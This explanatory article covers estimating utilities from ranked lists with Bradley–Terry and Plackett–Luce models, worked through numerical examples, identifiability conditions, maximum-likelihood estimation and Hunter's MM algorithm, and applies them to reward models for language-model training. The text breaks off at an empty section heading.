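# Learning a utility function from ranked lists rather than pairwise comparisons

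## Utilities, rankings and the softmax choice model

A utility function assigns a number to each of several options, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. These numbers can't be observed directly, so psychologists, economists and statisticians infer utilities that would account for people's behaviour, such as the order in which a voter ranks candidates on a ballot. Many of their methods use pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. A ranked list of several options contains many such comparisons. Given assumptions about the noise in people's choices, statisticians can calculate how much more informative a list is than a few separate pairs.

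The same problem comes up in training language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the basic steps of this technique for fitting a language model to people's judgements. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences among possible answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's utility (usually called its reward in AI training). Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

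Developers learn the scoring rule from human judgments because they cannot write it by hand. Lambert considers it effectively impossible to capture complex human values directly in one function, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. An annotator therefore sees a prompt, such as a request for advice on sleeping better, and ranks several answers from best to worst. Annotators could instead grade each answer from 1 to 5, but according to Lambert, common practice is to train on relative orderings. By ranking an answer first, the annotator claims only that it is better than the rest, and it may still be wrong. A complete ordering of K answers shown together is called a K-ranking, and developers can either train on it whole or split it into pairs first.

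### Utilities, weights and pairs

Suppose three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, have weights 4, 2 and 1. An answer's weight is the exponential of its utility, so the utilities are the natural logarithms of the weights, about 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C.

If an annotator ranked three answers in the order ABC every time, a thousand such lists would show that A is better than B and B better than C, but not by how much. People's rankings do vary, though, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) note that empirical and experimental studies almost always treat an individual's choices as probabilistic. The more often annotators swap two answers, the closer the answers' utilities probably are. Turning the frequency of swaps into a distance requires a model of the noise.

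For two items the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring an item is its share of the two weights:

P(A above B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, annotators prefer A to B with probability 4/6, or 2/3. They prefer A to C with probability 4/5, and B to C with probability 2/3. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. Elo chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

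Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w(A) gives an equivalent form in terms of utilities:

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Adding 10 to every utility multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves all the probabilities unchanged. No amount of data can therefore determine the absolute level of the utilities, so statisticians choose it by convention. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) require the utilities to sum to zero, which would make them 0.69, 0 and −0.69 in the example. Setting C's weight to 1 is another convention that describes the same preferences.

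### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to lists of any length. The annotator chooses an item as the best with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, and repeats with the remaining items until the list is complete. Each choice is called a stage. The softmax function gives the probabilities at each stage by exponentiating the utilities and dividing each result by the total, so the model is also called the softmax model of rankings.

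Write w(1) for the weight of the item in first place, w(2) for the item in second place, and so on down to w(K). The probability of the whole ranking is the product of its stages:

P(ranking) = w(1) / (w(1) + … + w(K)) × w(2) / (w(2) + … + w(K)) × … × w(K−1) / (w(K−1) + w(K))

There are K−1 factors because only one item is left for the last place. With K = 2, the single factor is the Bradley–Terry formula.

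In the example the weights add up to 7, so A comes first with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. If A is first, second place goes to B or C with weights 2 and 1. If B is first, it goes to A or C with weights 4 and 1, and if C is first, it goes to A or B with weights 4 and 2. Multiplying the probabilities for first and second place gives the probability of each of the six possible orders.

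| Order | First stage | Second stage | Probability | Rankings out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4/7 | 2/3 | 8/21 | 40 |
| ACB | 4/7 | 1/3 | 4/21 | 20 |
| BAC | 2/7 | 4/5 | 8/35 | 24 |
| BCA | 2/7 | 1/5 | 2/35 | 6 |
| CAB | 1/7 | 2/3 | 2/21 | 10 |
| CBA | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/21 | 5 |

Annotators return ABC, the order that matches the utilities, more often than any other, but only 38 per cent of the time. About one list in 21 is the exact reverse, CBA.

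The Plackett–Luce model is named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who supplied the rule for a single choice in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, and Plackett, who modelled whole orderings in *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975) and applied his results to election votes, among other data. Plackett defined a probability distribution over all r! orders of r objects with up to r!−1 free parameters, enough to represent any such distribution. For three answers, that is five parameters. The version now in general use, which Henery (2008) calls Plackett's first-order model in *Permutation Probabilities as Models for Horse Races*, needs only two, the ratios of the weights. The difference grows quickly with the length of the list. For nine answers, a fully general distribution has 362,879 free parameters and the Plackett–Luce model has eight.

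The model has other names in economics. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) calls it the rank-ordered logit and describes it as the standard regression model for ranked responses; *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) calls it the exploded logit. In a regression, each item's utility is a function of its measured features, in the simplest case a weighted sum. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and uses the text of the prompt and the answer as the features.

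The definition assumes that the annotator ranks from the top down. An annotator who instead eliminates the worst answer first, using a softmax rule for badness, is following a different model, because no such rule can reproduce the six probabilities in the table. C comes last in 64 rankings out of 105, B in 30 and A in 11, so the badness weights would have to be in the ratio 64 to 30 to 11. Once C was eliminated, B would be eliminated next in 30 cases out of 41, or 73 per cent. In the table, B is second to last in 40 of the 64 rankings that end with C, or 62.5 per cent.

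### Noise added to utilities

An equivalent description has no stages. The annotator forms a fresh, noisy impression of each answer, equal to its utility plus a random error, and sorts the answers by these impressions. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the lists have exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities. The Gumbel distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and the probability that a Gumbel error falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

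Hajek and colleagues define the model as a race, which is also the easiest way to see why this works. Each answer gets a random finishing time from an exponential distribution, the distribution of the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays, with an average of one divided by the answer's weight. A then takes a quarter of a minute on average, B half a minute and C a full minute. The chance that an answer finishes first is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, so A wins with probability 4/7. Exponential times are also memoryless, which means that once A has finished, the times B and C still need have the same distributions as they had at the start. The contest for second place is therefore a new race with weights 2 and 1, and the order of finish has the same distribution as the series of choices. Taking the negative logarithm of each finishing time turns small times into large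 scores, and each score equals the answer's utility plus standard Gumbel noise.

A standard Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28, nearly twice the gap of 0.69 between the utilities of A and B, so annotators reverse the two in a third of cases. The spread of the noise also sets the scale of utility, and a gap of 1 means that annotators favour the better answer by odds of about 2.7 to 1.

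So far, the only reason to choose the Gumbel distribution is convenience. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed comparing noisy impressions in 1927, used the normal distribution, and for pairs the two distributions are almost impossible to tell apart in practice. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment…*, Yellott (1977) asked whether any other noise could yield the softmax rule. He calls the Gumbel distribution the double exponential, and he credits Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley with showing that it yields the rule. The Bradley–Terry formula for pairs depends only on the difference between two errors, and Yellott found other, unappealing distributions for which this difference has the same distribution. If the rule must also hold when people choose the best of three items, only the Gumbel distribution yields it.

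Yellott also gave a reason to prefer Gumbel noise. If someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should not change. Among models that add independent, identically distributed noise to utilities, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

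Luce started from an assumption about choices, although Yellott recounts that in his 1959 book he also compared its predictions with Thurstone's and asked which kinds of noise would lead to the same rule. The assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives or Luce's choice axiom, is that the odds between two items do not depend on what else is on the list. In the example, the odds of choosing A rather than B are 2 to 1 when they are the only answers, and remain 2 to 1 (4/7 to 2/7) when C is present. Conversely, Luce proved that any rule for single choices that satisfies the axiom is equivalent to choosing in proportion to some set of fixed weights, a result restated in *Choosing to Rank* (2018). Applying such a rule repeatedly to a shrinking list produces the Plackett–Luce model.

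Treating a ranking as a series of repeated choices is a further assumption, because the axiom concerns the choice of one item and a person might rank items in some other way. In *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen therefore cite both the choice axiom and Luce's separate ranking postulate as premises for the Plackett–Luce family.

The probability that one item ranks above another in a full ranking is therefore the same as when the two are compared alone, as the table confirms. A ranks above B in the orders ABC, ACB and CAB, which account for 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 rankings out of 105, or 2/3, the Bradley–Terry probability for A and B. A ranks above C in 84 of 105, or 4/5, and B above C in 70 of 105, or 2/3, which also match the formula for pairs. The probabilities match because, in the race, whether A finishes before B depends only on their two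 finishing times.

The same holds for longer sublists. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out that a ranking has the same probability whether a person ranked only those items or ranked a larger set and then removed the others. An analyst can therefore pool lists with different contents, because the utility of answer A means the same thing whether the annotator saw A with two other answers or with eight. The analyst can also predict comparisons that no annotator has made. All of this depends on an axiom that people's choices systematically violate, as Gul and colleagues report.

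### Estimators and their errors

In practice, an analyst doesn't know the weights 4, 2 and 1 and must estimate the utilities from annotators' judgements. A few statistical terms describe how good these estimates are.

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. One estimator of the utility gap between A and B is the logarithm of the observed odds. If annotators prefer A in 660 of 1,000 comparisons, the estimate is ln(660/340), or about 0.66, while the true gap in this example is ln 2, or about 0.69.

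An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the data grow without limit. The log-odds rule is consistent because, with more comparisons, A's share of wins converges to 2/3 and the log-odds converge to 0.69, the true utility gap. A rule that estimates the gap as the difference between the two win shares is inconsistent because it converges to 1/3. More data makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

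An estimator's variance is the average squared distance of its estimates from their mean across new datasets of the same size. For the log-odds rule with 1,000 comparisons of A and B, the variance is about 0.0045, giving a typical error of 0.07. Four times as many comparisons would cut the variance to a quarter and halve the typical error.

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. More exactly, it measures how steeply the probability of the data falls, on average, as the quantity moves away from its true value. A single pairwise comparison in which the better item wins with probability p has Fisher information p(1 − p) about the utility gap. This is 2/9 for A against B and 4/25 for A against C. For two answers with weights of 99 and 1, it is less than 0.01 because the annotator's verdict is nearly certain in advance.

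Information from independent observations adds up, so 1,000 comparisons of A and B carry about 222 units. The inverse of 222 is 0.0045, which matches the variance of the log-odds rule. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the inverse of the Fisher information is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator can have. An estimator is unbiased if its guesses are right on average over repeated samples. Hajek and colleagues derive such a bound for Plackett–Luce rankings.

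The bound lets us compare estimators by their efficiency, which is the smallest achievable large-sample variance divided by the estimator's own variance. The log-odds rule, applied to all 1,000 comparisons, has an efficiency of essentially 1. If the analyst used only every second comparison, the rule would still be consistent, but its variance would double and its efficiency would drop to one half.

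## What rankings can reveal about utility

The log-odds rule turns 660 wins out of 1,000 into a utility gap of 0.66, although annotators gave only orders and none of them reported how much better A was. The size of the gap comes from assumptions about how often people reverse two items that lie a given distance apart. The argument has four premises:

1. Choices are noisy, so annotators sometimes place the worse answer higher.
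2. The analyst knows the form of the noise.
3. The noise has the same scale for all items, lists and annotators.
4. The comparison graph is connected. Its nodes are the items, with an edge wherever two items appeared in the same list, and in a connected graph a chain of edges leads from any item to any other.

Let F(x) be the probability that an item ranks above another whose utility is lower by x. F rises with x, so each probability p corresponds to exactly one utility gap, F⁻¹(p). In the softmax model, F⁻¹(p) is the log-odds of p. If A ranks above B two times in three, the gap between them is ln 2. If B ranks above C equally often, that gap is also ln 2, so A's utility exceeds C's by ln 4, or about 1.39, even if no annotator ever compared A with C.

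Data identify a quantity when different values of it always produce different probabilities for the data. Under the four premises, rankings identify utilities up to shift and scale. The probabilities of the rankings stay the same if we add a constant to all the utilities, or multiply all the utilities and the noise by the same positive number.

### Choices without noise

If an annotator always ranks A above B and B above C, the lists reveal only that order, and utilities of 100, 2 and 1 fit them as well as 3, 2 and 1. Longer lists don't help, because a perfectly consistent ranking of nine answers gives the order of all 36 pairs but doesn't show how large any of the gaps in utility are.

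Rare noise causes a milder version of the same problem. If A beats C in all of 1,000 comparisons, the chance of a reversal could still be 0.3 per cent, because at that rate about one set of 1,000 comparisons in twenty would contain no reversals. With 95 per cent confidence, the utility gap between A and C is therefore at least 5.8, but it has no upper limit, and the utilities that best fit the data are infinitely far apart.

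The variation also has to come from within individuals. If two-thirds of annotators always prefer A and the other third always prefer B, the log-odds measure how the group is split, not how strongly any annotator prefers one option to the other.

### The form of the noise

According to *Time will tell* (2018), it is well known but rarely stated that choices reveal nothing about preferences unless the analyst assumes something about the distribution of the noise. The option chosen more often can even be the one the annotator values less. Suppose an annotator values B above A by 1, but errors favour A by 2 in two-thirds of comparisons and B by 4 in the rest. The errors average zero, but the annotator still chooses A two-thirds of the time.

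This cannot happen when the errors are independent and come from a single distribution. Any pair of errors is then as likely as the same pair swapped, so their difference is symmetric around zero and the better item wins more than half the time. The analyst can also compare gaps without knowing F exactly. In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) assume only that people are more likely to choose an option the more strongly they prefer it, without the usual formulas. In the running example, that assumption is enough to place B halfway between A and C, because A beats B exactly as often as B beats C. If the gaps were unequal, three items would show only which gap was larger. Many closely spaced items would narrow the utilities down much further.

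A wrong assumption about noise can make expected utility theory appear to fail. The theory holds that people value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Anyone who follows it and prefers a sure payment to a gamble must keep that preference when an experimenter cuts the chance of winning each to a quarter of what it was. Many people switch to the gamble instead, which economists call the common ratio effect. But noise can produce the same pattern, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. Cutting the chances to a quarter also cuts the utility gap between the two options to a quarter. If the gap falls from 2 to 0.5 and each lottery has its own softmax error, the share of people choosing the safer option falls from 88 to 62 per cent, even though everyone still follows the theory. If the noise is in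 how people value the prizes, the share doesn't change.

An earlier review of 143 experiments found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78 per cent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid apply a stricter test, which requires the majority preference to switch, and find the effect in 41 per cent and its reverse in 7 per cent. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, describe a similar problem, in which people who maximise their average winnings can look systematically cautious or reckless when noise in their preferences combines with noise in their responses.

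### Testing the noise with lists

Pairwise comparisons can rule out some forms of noise. Yellott shows that each form implies a rule for predicting the results for one pair from the results for two others. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 80.0 per cent of the time with Gumbel noise, 80.6 per cent with normal noise and 77.8 per cent with exponential noise. Distinguishing Gumbel from normal noise in this example takes more than 20,000 comparisons of A and C.

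Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish Gumbel noise from its mirror image, which has its long tail on the low side, no matter how many are collected. The difference between two errors has a symmetric distribution, so flipping both errors leaves that distribution unchanged. Lists of three items can distinguish the two kinds of noise. The table shows how often each order would appear in 105 rankings, with the same utilities in both columns.

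| Order | Gumbel noise | Mirrored Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40 | 40 |
| ACB | 20 | 24 |
| BAC | 24 | 20 |
| BCA | 6 | 10 |
| CAB | 10 | 6 |
| CBA | 5 | 5 |

Both columns give the same total for every pair, such as 70 rankings with A above B. But the high tail of Gumbel noise occasionally lifts the weakest answer to the top, so C comes first in 15 rankings, against 11 with mirrored noise. The low tail of the mirrored noise occasionally drops the best answer to the bottom, so A comes last in 15 rankings instead of 11. (Mirrored noise also describes an annotator who builds the list from the worst answer upward by a softmax rule.)

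If choices among three items and the pairs within them follow the softmax rule, and the noise is independent and identically distributed, Yellott's 1977 theorem shows that the noise must be Gumbel, up to a shift or rescaling. Choices between pairs alone can also follow the rule when the noise is the mirror image of Gumbel noise, or when it has a distribution constructed by the statistician R. G. Laha that resembles neither Gumbel noise nor its mirror image.

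The proof uses the characteristic function, which breaks a distribution down into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase (the position of its peaks). When one error is subtracted from another, the phases cancel and only the amplitudes remain. Yellott's later paper, *Generalized Thurstone models for ranking* (1980), compares this to X-ray crystallography, where diffraction patterns also lose the phases. With three items, two differences share an error, such as B's error minus A's and C's error minus A's. The joint distribution of these differences fixes the phase at s plus the phase at t minus the phase at s + t, for any two frequencies s and t. This determines the phases except for a term proportional to frequency, which only shifts the whole distribution left or right.

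This reasoning requires amplitudes that never reach zero, which is true of all the familiar noise distributions. If pairwise probabilities fit the normal model exactly, no other independent, identically distributed noise could have produced them, so normal noise can be identified from pairs alone.

The 1980 paper extends these results to rankings. Within this family of models, if two forms of noise give the same probabilities for every choice from up to n items, they also give the same probabilities for every ranking of n items. Rankings therefore never reveal differences that choices miss, even though a ranking of n items has n! possible outcomes and a single choice has only n. To tell more exotic forms apart, an experimenter has to show more items together.

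Rankings save effort because each list of three gives three pairwise results as well as a first choice. The six possible orders have five free probabilities, so fitting two utility gaps leaves three checks on the model, compared with only one from separate pairs. A simple check is to count how often B beats C in the lists that rank A first. Under the softmax model, the odds among those lists are 2 to 1, the same as in all lists together. With mirrored noise, they are 5 to 3.

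Yellott thought such differences were practically impossible to detect, because a computer search found that the two models never differ by more than 0.05 in the probability of any order of three items. That seems too pessimistic for large data sets. In the running example, if the utilities are known, about 200 rankings are enough to pick the right model 95 per cent of the time. But a failed check doesn't show which assumption is wrong, and some noise can't be detected from rankings at all. If an annotator's good mood raises every impression on a list equally, for example, it cancels out of every comparison.

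### The unit of utility

Multiplying all the utilities and errors by the same positive number leaves every ranked list unchanged, so rankings can't determine the absolute size of the noise. A's lead of 1.39 over C means only that the lead is a little more than one standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose a second group of annotators returns lists that fit weights of 16, 4 and 1. Relative to each group's noise, the second group's utility gaps are twice as large as the first group's. The second group may care twice as much about the quality of the answers, or it may care equally and make errors half as large. An analyst who assumes both groups have the same noise level attributes the whole difference to utility.

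Utility is harder to infer from choices when the scale relating utility differences to log-odds varies from pair to pair. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) discusses an experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time against the rectangle with the more similar shape and 67 per cent of the time against the other. The log-odds were therefore 1.73 and 0.71, although the difference in area was the same.

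The same pattern appears in animals. In another study that He and Natenzon cite, female frogs chose male B over male A in 63 per cent of trials and A over C in 84 per cent. Given those figures, the softmax rule predicts that they would choose B over C in 90 per cent of trials, but they did so in only 69 per cent.

He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this by dividing each utility gap by a distance d, which is larger for options that are harder to compare:

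P(i above j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j))

The model provably has only one testable implication. If people usually prefer i to j and j to k, their preference for i over k must be more frequent than the weaker of those two preferences, unless all three are equally frequent. The softmax model requires it to be more frequent than the stronger of the two. Compared with softmax, the model's extra flexibility makes utilities harder to recover. With ten items, the analyst would have to estimate 45 distances and nine utility gaps from 45 pairwise probabilities, which is impossible without further restrictions on the distances.

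### Ten dollars and one cent

It is hard to treat reversal rates as a measure of strength of preference when someone always prefers $10.01 to $10. After 1,000 choices without a reversal, the softmax model puts the utility gap for that single cent at 5.8 or more, over eight times the gap between A and B. If the person is equally consistent about each further cent, the gap between $10 and $11 is at least 580.

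A large utility gap inferred from a reliable choice can give bad predictions once another option appears. Suppose the person is torn between 10 dollars and a cinema ticket and takes each half the time. If one extra cent raises the utility of the money by 5.8, they should take 10.01 dollars over the ticket 99.7 per cent of the time, which is absurd. This is a problem even if utility is defined as whatever number predicts choices.

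He and Natenzon trace this objection to the 1950s. In a version by the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still hesitates between the new bicycle and the pony, but immediately picks the new bicycle over the first. Experiments with lotteries show a similar effect. Students found two lotteries about equally attractive, and experimenters then offered a third that was plainly better than one of them. The students chose the third 95 per cent of the time against the lottery it improved on, but only 78 per cent of the time against the other.

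A more convincing reply drops the assumption of constant noise. Ten dollars and 10.01 dollars are so easy to compare that d is tiny, and even a trivial gap produces a near-certain choice. Alternatively, the noise may lie in people's tastes. Echenique and Tserenjigmid note that models with independent noise on each lottery can predict that someone will choose a plainly inferior lottery, while models with random tastes and consistent expected utility never do.

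In the cinema example, the value of the ticket would vary from day to day. If it is normally distributed with a mean of 10 dollars and a standard deviation of 2 dollars, raising the money offered from 10 dollars to 10.01 raises the share of choices for the money from 50 to about 50.2 per cent. The extra cent is then worth 0.008 units of utility when each sum is compared with the ticket, but at least 5.8 units when the two sums are compared directly with each other.

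These replies explain the cent example, but they also imply that reversal rates measure strength of preference relative to the difficulty of the comparison. The softmax estimate is therefore more credible for several distinct answers to a prompt than for two copies of the same answer, one with a typo.

Other kinds of evidence could help. People tend to respond faster when the gap in utility is larger, and *Time will tell* shows that, with symmetric noise, response times can reveal preferences between options that nobody has compared. Response times probably wouldn't solve the money example, because people would choose the extra cent as quickly as the child chose the better bicycle. Experimenters can also ask people directly how strong their preferences are, as in *Beyond choice*. That could separate a trivial gap from a large one, but only if people can answer accurately.

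### Items that never share a list

Suppose some annotators rank A, B and C, three answers to a question about sleep, and others rank D and E, two recipes written for a different prompt. Adding 100 to the utilities of both D and E doesn't change the probability of any ranking, because each stage of a ranking compares only items on the same list. A different constant can be added to the utilities in each unconnected group, so these rankings contain no evidence about whether A is better than D. If the noise also varies between prompts, each group has its own unit of utility as well.

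A list that included both A and D would link the groups, but annotators normally rank answers to the same prompt. Analysts can instead link prompts through features their answers share. Suppose utility depends only on the number of useful tips in an answer, and A has two, B one and C none. A value of 0.69 per tip fits their utilities. If D has three tips, its utility is 2.08, which is 0.69 more than A's. To compare A and D this way, the analyst must assume that a tip is worth the same in both prompts and that the prompt itself doesn't affect utility. A feature of the prompt, such as its length, adds the same amount to the utility of every answer to that prompt. It therefore has no effect on the rankings, so the analyst can't use them to estimate how much it adds.

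A reward model links prompts in the same way, but through the shared parameters of a neural network instead of the value per tip. Its scores for A and D look comparable, but they would fit the rankings just as well if every score for one of the prompts were 100 higher. Adding this constant doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores best, but it matters when developers average scores over many prompts or discard every answer below a fixed score.

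## Estimating utilities from whole rankings

The most direct way to use ranked lists is to find the utilities that make the observed lists most probable. Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B and C and return ABC, BCA and ACB. If the answers had equal weights, each of the six possible orders would have probability 1/6, and the chance of getting these three lists would be 1/216, or 0.46 per cent. Weights of 1.82, 1.22 and 1 for A, B and C raise the chance to 0.54 per cent, and no other weights do better. The full-ranking estimator returns those weights, which correspond to utilities of 0.60, 0.19 and 0.

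The true weights of 4, 2 and 1 give these lists a probability of 0.41 per cent, which is lower than equal weights give. This happens because the sample is tiny, and one of its three lists is BCA, an order that annotators return only six times in 105.

### The log-likelihood and its slope

The likelihood is the probability of the data, treated as a function of the utilities. If annotators work independently, it is a product over rankings, and each ranking is a product over stages. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with and peaks in the same place. If u(k) is the utility of the item in place k, one ranking contributes

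log P(ranking) = [u(1) − log(exp u(1) + … + exp u(K))] + … + [u(K−1) − log(exp u(K−1) + exp u(K))]

The log-likelihood adds up these contributions over all the rankings, which may have different lengths. For ABC, BCA and ACB it is

2u(A) + 2u(B) + 2u(C) − 3 log(w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) − 2 log(w(B) + w(C)) − log(w(A) + w(C))

Each utility appears twice because annotators chose each answer at two stages. The logarithms depend on which answers were available at each stage, which were all three at three stages, B and C at two, and A and C at one.

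Differentiating with respect to one item's utility gives the slope in that direction:

slope for item i = (stages at which annotators chose i) − (sum of w(i) / total weight on the list, over all stages with i on the list)

The sum is the expected number of times annotators choose i under the model, given what was available at each stage, so the slope is observed choices minus expected choices. With equal weights, the expected number for A is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.5, and annotators chose A twice, so the slope is +0.5. The slope is 0 for B and −0.5 for C. Annotators chose each answer twice, but C was available at all six stages and A at only four, so A's estimate should go up and C's should go down.

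At the peak every slope is zero, which means that each item's observed count equals its expected count. If 105 annotators returned the six orders exactly as often as the softmax model predicts for weights of 4, 2 and 1, they would choose A first 60 times and second 34 times, for a total of 94. The expected count for A under those weights is also 94: 60 at the first stage, 24 at the second stage of the 30 lists that start with B, and 10 at the second stage of the 15 lists that start with C. The observed and expected counts for B and C match too, so the estimator would recover the true weights exactly.

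Real samples never match the probabilities this exactly. However, *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that at the true utilities, observed and expected choices of each item agree on average in every list that includes it. With many lists, the discrepancies mostly cancel, so the likelihood peaks close to the true utilities.

### Why there are no false peaks

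The log-likelihood is concave in the utilities, meaning a straight line between two points on its surface never passes above the surface. It therefore has no lower peaks where an algorithm that keeps climbing could get stuck.

The log-likelihood is concave in the utilities, so its surface curves downwards or stays flat in every direction. Suppose the utilities move in some direction, for instance A up by 1, C down by 1 and B not at all. The utility terms in the log-likelihood change at a constant rate, so they have no curvature. The second derivative of each logarithm is the variance of the movement (1, 0 or −1) of an item drawn from the list with the softmax probabilities. This variance is 2/3 for a list of all three answers with equal weights. A variance is never negative and the logarithms are subtracted, so the second derivative of the log-likelihood is never positive. For a pair, raising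 one of the two utilities by 1 gives a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the raised item is preferred. This is the Fisher information of a single comparison.

The log-likelihood is flat only in directions that shift the utilities of all items on each list by the same amount. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves that with one utility fixed at zero, the log-likelihood is strictly concave exactly when the comparison graph is connected. A strictly concave log-likelihood has at most one maximum.

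This argument needs utilities and fails for weights. If A beats C, the log-likelihood includes −log(w(A) + w(C)), which curves upwards as w(C) changes.

### When a finite estimate exists

A concave function can keep rising forever without reaching a maximum. If every annotator returns the ranking ABC, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give each list a probability of 49 per cent. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 raise it to 98.7 per cent, and 20, 10 and 0 to 99.99 per cent. Widening the gaps always improves the fit, so no finite utilities are best.

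Hunter gives the necessary and sufficient condition for a finite, unique estimate, which L. R. Ford had stated for pairs in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, annotators must have ranked some member of each group above some member of the other at least once. If they always rank one group above the other, doubling the winning group's weights makes the observed choices more likely, no matter how many times the analyst repeats it. The condition is stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph, which only requires that, for each division, some list contain members of both groups.

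The lists ABC, BCA and ACB meet the condition. Without BCA, A would always come first and its estimated utility would be infinite. With three answers, the condition fails only if one answer always comes first or always comes last. In the running example, it fails in about 14 per cent of samples of five rankings and 1 per cent of samples of ten. It always fails with a single ranking, however long.

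Fitting the model can fail on large datasets too. Hunter fitted it to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which had 36 races with 43 drivers in each. He had to remove four of the 87 drivers because they came last in every race they entered.

Some of the finite estimates were still hard to believe. P. Jones, who entered one race and came fourth, had the highest listed utility, 4.15. M. Martin, who entered all 36 races and had an average place of 12.17, had a utility of 2.08. Taken literally, these estimates mean Jones would have odds of about 8 to 1 of beating Martin. But Jones's estimate has a standard error of 1.57, which reflects how little information one race provides.

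One way to keep estimates finite is to require every utility to lie between −b and b for some fixed b, as Hajek and colleagues do. If all the lists are identical, the estimate reaches the edge of that range, so the analyst's choice of b determines the result.

A more gradual approach is to subtract a penalty, such as half the sum of the squared utilities, from the log-likelihood. With this penalty, one ABC list gives utilities of 0.50, 0.04 and −0.54, and ten identical lists give 1.73, 0.01 and −1.74. A Bayesian analyst would get the same numbers by giving each utility a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then taking the most probable utilities given the lists. The order comes from the annotators, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on the penalty or prior. That influence fades as lists that meet Hunter's condition accumulate, because the log-likelihood grows with the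 data and the penalty doesn't.

### Hunter's algorithm

Setting the slopes to zero doesn't give a formula for the weights, because each weight also appears in the totals for the others. Plackett wrote in 1975 that only numerical methods could find the maximum. Hunter's method is simple enough to do by hand. At the peak, observed and expected choices are equal, so each weight satisfies

w(i) = (stages at which annotators chose i) / (sum of 1 / total weight on the list, over all stages with i on the list)

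The algorithm starts with any positive weights, uses them to calculate the right-hand side, takes the results as new weights and repeats. For ABC, BCA and ACB with starting weights of 1, the total weight is 3 at each first stage and 2 at each second stage.

| Answer | Stages won | Sum of 1 / total weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2 = 3/2 | 4/3 |
| B | 2 | 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 2 | 1 |
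| C | 2 | 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/2 = 5/2 | 4/5 |

Rescaling the weights so that C has weight 1 gives 1.67, 1.25 and 1. A further step gives 1.78, 1.23 and 1, and another gives 1.81, 1.22 and 1, close to the final 1.82, 1.22 and 1. The first step alone achieves 96 per cent of the possible rise in the log-likelihood.

Each step is guaranteed not to lower the likelihood, although feeding a formula its own output often fails to converge in general. The logarithm curves downwards, so it never rises above its tangent lines. Hunter replaces the logarithm of each total with its tangent at the current weights. The log-likelihood subtracts these logarithms, so the result is a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at the current weights and never exceeds it elsewhere. Each weight appears in separate terms of this function, so the analyst can maximise it one weight at a time, which gives the update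 above. At the new weights, the log-likelihood is at least as high as the simpler function, which is at least as high as the old log-likelihood.

Minorisation–maximisation (MM) is named for its two steps, finding a function that lies below the target and then maximising that function. If a finite estimate exists, MM converges to it from any starting point.

On the NASCAR data, MM took 26 steps and 0.22 million arithmetic operations. Hunter compared it with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood as well as its slope and has to invert an 82-by-82 matrix at every step. Newton's method failed to find the maximum on its own, so Hunter switched to MM steps whenever the likelihood fell. The combination took ten steps but 14.45 million operations.

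MM can be slow. According to *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019), it converges at essentially the same rate as gradient descent, the basic method of taking small steps that improve the fit. MM can take thousands of steps when the data connect some items only weakly.

### Utilities from a random walk

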